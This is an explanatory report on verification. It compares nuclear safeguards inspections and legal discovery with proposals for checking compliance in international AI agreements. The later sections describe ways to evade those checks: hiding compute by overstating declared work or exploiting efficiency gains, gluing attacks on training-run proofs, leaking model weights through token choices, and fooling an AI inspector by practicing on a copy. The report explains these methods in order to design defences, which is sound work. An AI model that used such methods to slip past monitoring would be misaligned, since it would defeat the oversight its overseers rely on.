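Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material, a system called safeguards. Each country declares what it has. The declaration is correct if everything on it is as described, and complete if it leaves nothing out. According to the Vienna research center VCDNP (2024), the standard agreement covers both. It requires the IAEA to ensure that all the material in a country's peaceful nuclear activities is under safeguards, and to verify that none of it goes into weapons.

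Inspectors check whether a country's declaration is correct by accounting for its nuclear material. At each plant, they take the amount present at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they measure at the end. They can weigh any declared item, but they cannot draw a random sample of undeclared ones. A requesting party at least knows the size of its opponent's null set, say 850,000 documents. Undeclared uranium could be in any building in the country, or there might not be any.

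Richard Hooper, who managed a reform of the inspection system in the 1990s, explains in an IAEA (2003) article that inspectors used to assume a country's first declaration was complete. They began testing that assumption routinely only in 1991. Hooper adds that they cannot test it well unless the country cooperates closely, which sometimes includes giving them access to people and places when it has no legal duty to do so.

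### North Korea: plutonium of the wrong age

In May 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for a bomb. It said the plutonium came from a single run in 1990, using a few damaged fuel rods from a small reactor at Yongbyon. It let inspectors take samples at the separation plant. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) describes how the results contradicted the declaration.

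The inspectors wiped the insides of the sealed cabinets where technicians had handled freshly purified plutonium. One form of the metal, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Purification removes the americium, so any found later has formed since then. If R is the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241, the time since purification is ln(1 + R)/0.0485 years. A ratio of 5% means about one year, 10% about two, and 16% about three. The samples pointed to separate purification runs in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

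The share of plutonium-240 also differed between the plutonium in the waste and the plutonium that North Korea presented as its product. The shares would have matched if both had come from the same fuel rods. North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste. Some American and IAEA officials thought a few of the discrepancies might have innocent explanations, but not those found in the cabinets.

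The samples proved that North Korea's declaration was wrong, but not by how much. *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) warned of additional plutonium in "grams or kilograms". The extra plutonium amounted to a few tens of grams at most if it came from a research reactor, but it could have been several kilograms if it came from the reactor at Yongbyon that North Korea had named. Albright reports estimates of 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two weapons.

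Waste from the undeclared runs might have settled the question. Satellite photographs showed a two-story building near the plant, and later ones showed earth piled around its lower floor. Inspectors had visited the building in September 1992 and seen only one story. When they asked to examine what was underneath, North Korea refused, saying the site was military and the request relied on another country's intelligence. The IAEA answered that its own samples had raised the doubt. In February 1993, the agency formally requested access to this site and one other. North Korea announced the next month that it would leave the treaty, and on April 1 the agency's board found the country in breach and reported it to the UN Security Council.

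Inspectors wanted to test a few hundred fuel rods from known positions in North Korea's reactor to learn whether the fuel had been there since 1986. In spring 1994, North Korea unloaded the reactor so fast that inspectors lost the chance to select the rods. It offered to let them sample rods from the storage pond afterward, but by then nobody could have told where in the reactor each rod had been. As its own sanction, the IAEA suspended technical aid worth about $250,000 a year, and North Korea responded by leaving the agency. Hooper reported in 2003 that the IAEA still could not conclude whether the 1992 declaration was complete.

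### Iraq: a hidden program beside the inspected one

Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear research center, Tuwaitha, twice a year. The facilities they inspected took up little more than a quarter of the site (Thorne, 1992, *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*). Iraqi scientists had been developing equipment there to enrich uranium for weapons since 1982. Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimate that the whole program employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers.

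Iraq used huge magnets to separate uranium-235, the kind that can fuel a bomb, from the heavier uranium-238. The United States had used this method in the 1940s and dropped it, and intelligence agencies and outside experts overlooked the possibility that anyone would revive it. In the IAEA's defense, Davis and Kay, who both took part in the later inspections, say its job was to track declared material, not to search buildings. The agency had the power to demand a special inspection but had never used it, and no government had given it evidence that would have justified one in Iraq.

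After the war, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. Iraq first declared that it had no material usable in weapons. The first team found wrecked and emptied buildings, but at Tarmiya, a site Iraq said was a transformer factory, they noticed an electricity supply far too large for one. A defector then described the magnet program, and satellites showed trucks moving large round objects. On June 23, 1991, Iraqi guards kept inspectors out of the base where the trucks had gone, and it was empty by the time they got in three days later.

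The inspectors gave no notice before their next attempt. While guards held them at the gate of another base, two of them climbed a water tower and saw about a hundred trucks leaving by the back. Others drove around the base and came under fire while photographing the convoy. On July 7, Iraq declared its enrichment work, along with nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported.

The inspectors made these finds by following specific leads. Similarly, sampling one executive's mailbox works far better than sampling across a whole company. But even with unlimited access and good leads, the inspectors missed things. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq released considerable concealed information about its centrifuges and bomb design only after Hussein Kamel, a general who had supervised the weapons programs, left the country in August 1995. Inspectors had been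 searching for four years by then.

Inspectors in Iraq could not prove that no weapons remained. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded, citing among other things Iraq's failure to account for old weapons, but they found no stockpiles. A gap in the records can mean that a country is hiding weapons, or only that it destroyed them and kept no proof.

### South Africa: rebuilding the past from records

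South Africa built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 without mentioning them. It gave inspectors an inventory that included highly enriched uranium from a pilot plant. The inspectors had to reconstruct the plant's whole history to check whether it had made more uranium than South Africa declared.

Inspectors used the fact that enrichment does not destroy uranium-235. Any uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant must leave it in the enriched product, in the leftover depleted uranium, or as losses. If the known outputs add up to less than the input, the difference could be a hidden stock. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported an apparent discrepancy of this sort.

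Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that dismantled the weapons, explains why the balance was so hard to close. More than 270 cylinders of depleted uranium held far more uranium-235 in total than the weapons material, and nobody had measured their contents accurately, because they were worth little. If a plant leaves 400 tonnes of depleted uranium, an error of 0.01 percentage points in its uranium-235 content amounts to 40 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb.

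The inspectors therefore asked instead how much the plant could have produced. They examined many thousands of operating records, some from the 1970s, including feed registers and records of shutdowns and electricity use. South Africa had kept these records although its agreement required only five years' worth. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concluded that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have made, and that the discrepancy had shrunk to within normal uncertainty.

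President de Klerk revealed the weapons program on March 24, 1993, well into this work. In 1992, inspectors had asked to see a desert site called Vastrap, where they found a corrugated metal building that the air force said it used as a store and workshop. They reported no evidence that anyone had tested a nuclear explosive there. Their report was accurate, but South Africa had dug two test shafts at the site and, according to Stumpf, had put up a corrugated iron shed over one of them. That shed was probably the building the inspectors saw. South Africa had no duty to disclose a program that had already ended, so its declaration of material could be complete while the inspectors knew nothing about the bombs.

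South Africa's cooperation had limits too. It withheld shipping documents that would have identified its foreign suppliers, and officials finished destroying most of the weapons program's classified papers the day before de Klerk's speech. But it let inspectors visit every place they asked to see, and the surviving records were consistent with each other, including those of weapons uranium moving between the two state bodies involved. Unlike North Korea, South Africa had a reason to help the inspectors, because it wanted the world to believe it.

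### What the Additional Protocol added

In May 1997, the IAEA's board approved a model for the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that widens what a country must declare and where inspectors may go. The text appears in the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997).

A country now also has to describe every building on a nuclear site, its uranium mines, its factories for sensitive equipment, and research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if the research uses no nuclear material. The last requirement covers work like Iraq's early experiments. The country must also report exports of listed equipment, and the IAEA can ask the importing country to confirm them, so one country's report may reveal what another left out, as the lawsuit against CVS revealed the insurers' missing documents.

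Inspectors can visit any place on a declared site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They choose places selectively, and the protocol forbids them to check every declaration "mechanistically or systematically". They can also ask to take environmental samples at locations the country never declared. If they find an inconsistency, they must give the country a chance to explain it before drawing a conclusion.

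The IAEA compares all this with satellite images, scientific papers and tips from other governments, and assesses the country as a whole instead of one plant at a time. Hooper lists some of the questions its analysts ask: whether imports fit the declared program, whether production fits the stated use, and how the country could plausibly obtain weapons material. For a country without the protocol, they reach no formal conclusion on whether its declaration is complete.

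No country has to sign the additional protocol. The IAEA's *Additional Protocol* reports that the agreement was in force with 141 countries and Euratom, the European nuclear community, in March 2023. A country that plans to cheat can stay out, although doing so may draw attention.

### Managed access

Inspectors who can enter any building may see things unrelated to the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with this through managed access. Any member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection at a place it names. The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* allows only specially designated inspectors to conduct these inspections.

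The host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit chemical analysis to the presence or absence of banned chemicals and their traces. It can also ask the inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has shielded has nothing to do with the suspected violation. If it keeps a room closed, for example, it might open the pipes leading into it for sampling.

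These measures protect secrets but make violations harder to find. If inspectors choose 10 of 50 buildings, they have only a 20% chance of entering the one that matters. The host can also clean up while it negotiates over access, which may take up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country. Meanwhile, the inspectors can watch vehicles leaving the site, so a convoy like Iraq's would be hard to miss.

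Nobody knows how well this would work, because no country had requested a challenge inspection by the end of 2024. An accuser has to name a place and may have to expose its intelligence sources. If the team finds nothing, the accused can claim to be innocent. The accused may also demand an inspection in return. Members have used milder procedures instead. For example, after Syria joined in 2013, inspectors spent more than a decade questioning gaps in its declaration. The possibility of a challenge inspection may still have deterred somebody, but in the inspection game an audit has no deterrent effect if nobody is willing to order it.

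### Checks that reveal only a yes or no

Inspectors counting nuclear warheads face an extreme version of the privacy problem. They must confirm that an object is a real warhead, but any detailed measurement of it could reveal how to build one. An information barrier is a sealed device that takes the measurement, compares it with an agreed threshold, and shows only a green or red light. It might test whether a container holds more than a certain mass of weapons-grade plutonium. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002.

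Both sides have to trust the device. The host worries that it secretly stores the measurements, and the inspector worries about a hidden switch that turns the light green. They can build several identical copies and let the inspector choose one to use and another to take apart, but this may still miss a well-hidden flaw in the electronics.

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid measuring the secret at all in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014). A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and tells them nothing else. Here the statement is that two objects are the same. The procedure works like this:

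1. The two sides agree on a reference warhead that the inspector has reason to trust, perhaps one chosen at random from a deployed missile.
2. Out of the inspector's sight, the host prepares several sets of neutron detectors. It preloads each detector with a number N minus the count it expects the reference warhead to let through at that position.
3. The inspector decides at random which set to use with the reference warhead and which with the warhead under test.
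4. A beam of neutrons passes through each object, and every detector adds what it catches to its preloaded count.
5. The inspector reads the totals. If the objects match, every detector shows about N.

Suppose N is 5,000. The host preloads 4,000 counts in the detector behind a dense part that lets 1,000 neutrons through, and 1,500 in the detector behind a thin part that lets 3,500 through. Both detectors end at 5,000, so the totals don't reveal which part is dense. The preloaded counts vary randomly, as real counts would, so the scatter doesn't reveal it either. If the host substitutes a fake whose dense part lets 1,400 neutrons through, that detector shows 5,400. Chance alone would typically shift the total by only about 71, the square root of 5,000.

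The host could try preparing one set of detectors to suit the fake, but it does not know which object the inspector will pair with which set. It would have a 50% chance of escaping detection once, and about a 3% chance of doing so five times in a row. A host that presents a fake also reveals secret information, because the totals then show how the two objects differ. In the critical points protocol for discovery, too, only a dishonest party reveals more than it has to.

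The 2014 paper tested the idea in computer simulations. Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico then built a laboratory version, described in *A Physical Zero-Knowledge Object-Comparison System for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2016). Their detectors contained droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, so there were no electronics to tamper with. The system could tell whether two arrangements of two-inch aluminum and steel cubes matched, without revealing the pattern. This is good evidence that the physics works, but metal cubes are much simpler than a warhead, and nobody in the experiment was trying to cheat.

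The method also requires a genuine reference warhead, because if the reference is a fake, identical fakes will match it perfectly. It tests only the objects the host brings to the inspector, so it checks the correctness of a declaration but cannot detect a warhead in an undeclared bunker.

### Whether a state can afford to be inspected

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the conflict between monitoring and secrecy is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement needs enough monitoring to catch cheating, but monitoring also shows an enemy where a country's forces are and how strong they are, which could help the enemy attack. If the least monitoring that would catch cheating reveals more than a country can safely show, no deal is possible, even if both sides would prefer to disarm.

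Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in Iraq after the Gulf War, in the great-power rivalry between the world wars, and in the Cold War. They estimate that these three cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq had some reason to fear that inspections would be used for spying. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that U.S. intelligence had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's security services.

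The argument is persuasive but hard to test, because a cheating state and an honest state with secrets raise the same objection. North Korea said that inspectors would expose military sites. That concern may have been sincere, but North Korea was probably also hiding plutonium waste. Governments may also refuse arms control because they want the weapons or doubt that anyone would punish a violation, and better monitoring would solve neither problem. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told American interrogators that he had wanted to keep Iran unsure about Iraq's weapons, a different motive for secrecy than fear of an American attack.

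The amount that monitoring reveals can also vary. Managed access and information barriers are meant to reduce it, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of each other's missile bases from 1988. Coe and Vaynman could reply that relations had improved by then, so revealing secrets was less dangerous. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that the technology matters too. Inspectors need to look at much more to find a violation if the technology is found throughout an economy and its military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones.

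A company that objects to an audit of its null set makes a similar argument, and a judge cannot tell from the objection alone whether the company is protecting trade secrets or a damaging email. But a company usually has less to fear from disclosure than a state does, because a judge can punish an opponent who misuses the company's documents, while a state cannot take back missile locations once a rival army knows them.

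### Inspection in 2026

Inspection of U.S. and Russian strategic weapons has stopped. New START, the last treaty limiting them, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the host told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads, which were covered to hide their shape. The host had to declare its counts before it knew which missile they would choose, which is a better safeguard than most discovery protocols have. But the inspectors could visit only declared bases, and each side relied on its own satellites to look for undeclared missiles.

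The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. Satellite images can still show how many silos and submarines there are, but not how many warheads are inside a missile.

The IAEA still works in most of the world, but Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 15 countries still had an old form of agreement meant for those with little or no nuclear material. The agency no longer draws conclusions for countries with that agreement. Iran is a far more serious case. It restricted inspections after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and by that November the IAEA could no longer verify what had happened to about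 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. Inspectors had measured that stock for years, but once they lose access, they also can't be sure that a declaration is correct.

### How discovery differs

Two lawyers who read the same email may disagree on whether it is responsive, whereas laboratories that test the same plutonium will usually agree on its age. Documents also aren't governed by physical law as uranium-235 is, so a party can relabel a thousand emails without creating a detectable imbalance. The nearest equivalent to South Africa's operating records would be the logs of a mail server. If the logs record that an executive received 40,000 messages in a year and the collection contains 31,000, someone should explain the other 9,000. This comparison would test whether the collection is complete with almost no loss of privacy, but it would not expose a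 false label.

Inspectors can also tolerate larger gaps than parties to a lawsuit, where one email may decide the outcome. They are looking for enough material to make a bomb, about 8 kilograms for plutonium, so they can miss a few grams.

Discovery is easier to enforce than arms-control inspection. The IAEA could only report North Korea to the Security Council, and North Korea could leave. A defendant can leave a lawsuit only by settling or losing. A judge can order the defendant to open its files and, if it has destroyed them, bar the defense that the files would have tested, as happened to Tellermate.

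Nuclear inspectors often have a wider right to look than parties in American lawsuits do. Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors can visit a building on a nuclear site without first showing that something is wrong, while many American judges require a "specific deficiency" before they will order an audit. The IAEA used to assume that a country's first declaration was complete, but it dropped that assumption after one country had exploited the gaps in its system for a decade. Judges who insist on a visible deficiency still assume much the same about a document production, although they have far more power than the IAEA to act on what an audit finds.

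Arms inspectors also have more time than a party to a lawsuit. Because a treaty continues, they can return each year, compare new samples with old ones, and follow up when a defector appears four years later, although the inspected country has just as long to learn their habits. Once a lawsuit ends, usually in a settlement, the requesting party has little reason to keep looking. The producing party's duty to preserve the excluded documents normally ends then too, and it may lawfully delete them.

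## Verifying AI agreements when the inspected party holds the chips and the logs

Suppose two rival governments agree not to train AI models above a certain size, or not to release models that fail agreed safety tests. Each will want proof that the other is complying, but the inspected government owns the data centers and keeps their logs. It will also refuse to show its rival its training data, code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because the rival could copy them. It could therefore declare nine training runs truthfully and leave out a tenth.

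*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for checking such declarations. Most of the team worked at RAND, an American research organization, and they interviewed 18 experts. Their plan covers only large-scale computing, meaning what thousands of high-end AI chips can do over several months. Checks that rely on sampling and estimates would struggle to tell smaller violations from statistical noise.

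### Four claims to check

Under the plan, each party declares its large clusters of AI chips and what it used them for. The verifier then checks four claims:

1. The declared work happened as described.
2. That work obeyed the rules.
3. The declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
4. The party has no other large clusters.

A cheat has to defeat only one of the four checks and will choose the weakest. If three of the checks would each catch a violation 95% of the time and the fourth only 30% of the time, the whole system catches a cheat only about 30% of the time. A party could also split a violation, hiding half the work on declared chips and half on undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this by setting each check's limit at half the overall limit.

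To keep the models secret, the two sides could build a small "trusted cluster". The verifier would supply and secure the computers, while the inspected party would guard the room and limit what leaves it, perhaps to a single yes or no. Information barriers in warhead inspection serve the same purpose. Alternatively, the two sides could use chips with a feature called Confidential Computing, which lets an agreed program work on encrypted data without revealing the data to anyone. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. The pilot is encouraging, but Anthropic volunteered for it, and a state that wants to cheat would be much harder to inspect.

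### Six sources of evidence

The plan combines six "layers" of verification. Each could in principle check all four claims by itself, so the others would serve as backup.

| Layer | How it would work | Main obstacle in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips sign a record of the work they did | Attackers have often broken such features |
| Network taps | Devices record samples of the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
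| Sensors | Meters track power use, and trusted computers rerun some of the declared work | Nobody has a complete method for inferring work from power use |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff meet the verifier regularly and in private | A few loyal accomplices may be enough to cheat |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Governments spy on each other, as they already do | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

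Baker and colleagues judged that the three layers based on people could start with little preparation. They thought a determined state could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers made substantial progress. They could sketch a plausible answer to every problem they found, but engineers had yet to build many of the devices involved or test them against attack.

The chips' own security features would reveal the most about what the chips did, but those features are hard to trust. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's features of this kind. The inspected party would have the chips in its own buildings and might have designed them. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million chips at $30,000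 each would cost $120 billion.

In lawsuits, an anonymous letter or a witness has exposed withheld documents, but only by luck. The whistleblower program would give employees a routine way to report. They would regularly visit an office that the verifier controls, all for the same length of time, so that their employer could not tell who had reported something. Each visitor could read the parts of the declaration that concern their own work and point out anything false. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models, so a secret project on that scale would once have involved many potential witnesses. As AI takes over more of the engineering, a state could run such a project with fewer people who know about it.

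### Matching chip time to declared work

The plan's main check for completeness is compute accounting. The verifier measures how much computing a site did and checks whether the declared work accounts for nearly all of it. Nuclear inspectors similarly compare the amount of uranium that entered a plant with the amount that came out.

A site with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours available over 90 days. If the declared work explains all but 3% of them, 6.5 million chip-hours are unaccounted for. At 4×10^14 useful operations per chip per second, roughly 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at a common precision, that is enough for about 9×10^24 operations. This is slightly less than the 10^25 training operations above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

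| Share unexplained | Chip-hours | Equivalent chips running for 90 days | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.65 million | 300 | 0.9×10^24 |
| 1% | 2.2 million | 1,000 | 3.1×10^24 |
| 3% | 6.5 million | 3,000 | 9.3×10^24 |
| 10% | 21.6 million | 10,000 | 3.1×10^25 |

Three thousand chips running for three months would count as large-scale under the plan's definition. So a verifier who can explain 97% of this site's activity may still have missed a run the agreement was meant to catch. A low elusion rate misleads in the same way when the null set is large. The inspected party could also spread the hidden run over ten such sites, leaving only 0.3% unexplained at each.

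It is doubtful that anyone can measure the unexplained share to within 3%. A meter can show that a chip was busy, but not how much useful work it did. Depending on the task and the skill of the programmers, a chip may do anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of the operations it is capable of. One method that Baker and colleagues describe therefore assumes that the party ran its declared work efficiently:

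chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × achievable utilization).

The answer depends heavily on the last term. Suppose the verifier believes that no one can get more than 4×10^14 useful operations a second from these chips, but the inspected party has secretly found a way to run them 5% faster. It can finish the declared work in 95% of the time the verifier expects, and the accounts will still balance. That leaves it 10.3 million chip-hours, enough for about 1.6×10^25 secret operations.

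The verifier could guard against this by assuming a higher top speed, such as 4.4×10^14. But then an honest party running at 4×10^14 would appear unable to explain 9% of its chip time, or almost 20 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier help honest parties reach the assumed efficiency, possibly for a fee, since greater efficiency would save them money. An honest party might accept, but a rival's engineers would then be advising it on its most valuable machines.

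A second method estimates operations from electricity use, but the energy needed for each operation varies with the type of calculation, the temperature and the age of the chip. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models, the time of day changed their training speed by 1% to 2%. A third method compares the detailed pattern of power use with the pattern the declared work should produce. This could catch a party that runs its work with a faster program, because that program would probably produce a different pattern. But a party might learn to fake the pattern in less time, and in 2025 nobody knew how hard that would be.

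Baker and colleagues accept that outside sensors suit agreements that can tolerate a small fraction of computing going undeclared. That fraction will become more dangerous as developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing.

A party could also make the accounts balance by overstating the computation it declares. It might list the same job twice, add pointless calculations to a program without running them, or declare that it ran a model whose answers it could predict with less computation. The verifier can look for duplicates and ask for the model's intermediate results. The pointless calculations are the hardest of the three to detect, because the verifier has to decide which parts of an unfamiliar program were unnecessary.

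### Chips outside the declared sites

Compute accounting covers only the clusters the verifier knows about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests checking a known data center for extra chips by counting the chips using their unique identifiers and comparing the building's expected and actual power use. Adding 3,000 chips to a site of 100,000 would raise the chips' power use by about 3%, so the verifier would need a very accurate estimate of expected power use to detect them.

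To detect chips hidden elsewhere, Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of chips from the factory until their owners destroy them. If a country has bought a million chips and diverted 3,000 to a secret site, inspectors who ask to see 1,000 at random have a 95% chance of picking at least one diverted chip. They would need to give little notice, so that nobody had time to bring that chip back. This could work well because the manufacturer, not the inspected party, supplies the list to sample from. A party requesting emails has no such list of those it should have received.

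Tracking chips through a register fails if the manufacturer helps the cheat, and millions of chips were already in use before anyone kept one. Satellites can help find large data centers, but a country could build one underground or underwater, or spread the work over many small sites. Hiding the work in these ways would involve builders and suppliers, who could be witnesses.

### Rerunning parts of a training run

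A verifier can check that a declared training run happened by repeating some of it. During training, a computer adjusts the model's weights in many small steps, and developers regularly save snapshots called checkpoints. In 2021, researchers proposed "proof of learning", in which a verifier picks pairs of neighboring checkpoints at random, reruns the training between them, and checks whether the first leads to the second. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit adapted the idea to verify compliance with rules on large training runs, and proposed that the chips securely log some values that the rerun would have to reproduce.

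Suppose the 90-day run above used the whole site and saved 10,000 checkpoints, about one every 13 minutes. If 3% of the segments between checkpoints are false, rerunning 100 random segments has a 95% chance of including at least one false segment. The rerun takes 1% of the original computing, which 1,000 trusted chips of the same speed could do in 90 days.

A party might need to fake only one segment, however. In a gluing attack, it presents pieces of different training runs as a single run. Every segment is genuine except the one where the pieces join, and the same sample of 100 has only a 1% chance of including that segment. Random sampling would probably miss it, just as it would probably miss one hidden email. Unlike a requesting party, though, the verifier can test every segment automatically with little compute, for example by looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

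The same party could also train a model one way, then construct different data or starting weights that seem to lead to it. According to Baker and colleagues, Choi and others proposed defenses against this in 2023, called "proof of training data". The party must start from verifiably random weights and train on its data in a verifiably random order, which rules out any trick that depends on arranging the data. The verifier also tests whether each checkpoint has memorized the data it supposedly saw most recently, because a checkpoint trained on other data usually won't have memorized it.

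Random differences between chips make an exact rerun difficult, but in some of the 2023 experiments those differences were small compared with the discrepancies that cheating caused. This is good early evidence, but the tests were limited. The defenses also don't fit every kind of training. In some reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily, the model generates its own data during training, so nobody can shuffle that data in advance.

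The training program itself could also be dishonest. It might ignore the training data and simply copy in weights that the party had prepared earlier. To prevent this, the verifier could insist that every update have the form

W(i+1) = W(i) + u(g(1), …, g(i)),

where W(i) is the set of weights after step i, each g is a gradient (the direction in which the weights should change to reduce the model's errors), and u is a short formula. A program restricted to this form has much less room for stored weights. The verifier would still need to inspect the part that calculates the errors.

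These tests apply only to runs the party declares. If it trained one model honestly and another in secret, the honest run would pass every rerun, and only compute accounting or a witness could reveal the secret one.

### Rechecking what a model wrote

Once a model is in use, a verifier can check whether the company is running the version that passed its safety tests by regenerating some of the model's answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one using a random number. If the company records the seed, the starting value that determines those random numbers, rerunning the same model on the same prompt with that seed should produce the same tokens.

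*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a fast version of this check. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through the model in a single pass, which gives the token probabilities at every position. It then applies the recorded seed and counts the tokens that don't match. The method was designed to catch a hacked server leaking a model's weights by encoding them in its choice of words. Each mismatched token could carry up to log2(V) bits, where V is the number of tokens the model can choose from, or about 17 bits when V is 128,000.

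Honest operators' servers produce a few mismatches too. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. This may change the choice between two almost equally likely tokens. Baker and colleagues list six such obstacles and conclude that operators can remove all of them, for example by using whole-number arithmetic and rerunning the same batches of prompts together. They estimate that storing the data would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of running the model.

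Where exact repetition isn't possible, the verifier must decide how many mismatches are too many. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) does this by pooling the evidence over whole responses in a running score called an e-process. The score starts at 1, and its expected value never rises above 1 if the server is honest. The chance that an honest server's score reaches 100 is therefore at most 1%, however long the check continues. The verifier can look at the score after every response without raising this limit on false alarms, which avoids the problem of testing until a sample passes.

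In tests on four models, the method detected every server that ignored the seed when choosing tokens, and several that took it into account. The earlier token-by-token rule missed the first kind and flagged nearly every harmless server. The method's guarantee assumes that the honest servers used to calibrate the test behave like the one under inspection. A state that supplied its own calibration data would have reason to make its honest servers look erratic.

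In both papers, the verifier is the model's owner, who already has the weights and distrusts only the server. A foreign verifier would have to run the check in a trusted cluster and would see only the conversations the company had recorded. A company that ran a second, undeclared model for its own researchers could leave that model's answers out of the record.

### How this compares with a document search

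Baker and colleagues borrow openly from nuclear inspection, including its tamper-evident cameras and its checks of building plans for hidden rooms. This report adds the comparison with legal discovery, which fits some parts of the problem better than others.

A producing party usually draws its own validation sample, so it could draw several and report the best one. Baker and colleagues suggest letting the verifier draw the sample blind. For each record, the company sends a hash, a short code that is calculated from the record but does not reveal its contents. The verifier picks some hashes at random, and the company must keep the matching records for later examination. If the company alters a record afterward, the hash will no longer match. The verifier should delay announcing its choices, because a company that learned of each one immediately could still adjust its later behavior.

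Litigants could copy this with little effort. A producing party could hand over a hash of every document in its collection, along with the document's label, before a judge or the opponent drew the sample. The party could not then draw a second sample in private or change a label after learning which documents were in the sample. But the hashes would not show whether the labels were right, or whether the party had left documents out of the collection.

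Deciding what counts as a violation may be easier in AI agreements than in document review. A computer can test whether a training run used more than 10^25 operations, and two honest verifiers should get the same answer, whereas two lawyers often disagree about whether a document is relevant. Many rules would be less clear-cut. For example, an agreement might ban training on dangerous biological data, which a party could disguise as something else. The party also labels its own workloads. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. That claim might be true, but someone independent should check it, as they should check a large set of emails that one side has labeled non-responsive.

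The tests must also be run without leaking secrets. Human auditors can follow up on what they find, but they remember what they saw. Fixed software avoids this problem but can test only for tricks its developers foresaw. An AI agent could investigate as a person would, and the two sides could then erase its memory. In 2025, Baker and colleagues were unsure when agents would be capable enough to do this. Agents have improved greatly since then, so the bigger doubt now is whether the inspected party could learn to fool the agent by practicing on a copy, as a litigant might if a language model served as the neutral reader.

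The greatest difference from a document search is that an outsider can roughly estimate how much computing there is to account for. Large-scale computing requires a great deal of electricity and expensive chips that other companies make, so a verifier can compare the declaration with an independent estimate. There is no similar outside figure for how many responsive emails a company should have. Verifiers, like nuclear inspectors, can also tolerate small misses, because a secret experiment on ten chips would rarely matter.

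A verifier has less power than a judge to act when a check finds something odd. Baker and colleagues list steps a verifier could take after an ambiguous result under an AI agreement, such as 3% of chip time being unexplained. These range from asking for an explanation to demanding that the party temporarily shut down a cluster. A state could refuse any of these requests, as North Korea did when inspectors asked to see its nuclear waste site.

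### The auditors in the White House accord

The United States has no treaty of this kind, but six American companies have agreed to outside audits. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. xAI is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

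*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarizes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as it wants, an internal team checks that monitoring, an outside auditor assesses it, and a board committee receives the reports. The auditor's task is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*.

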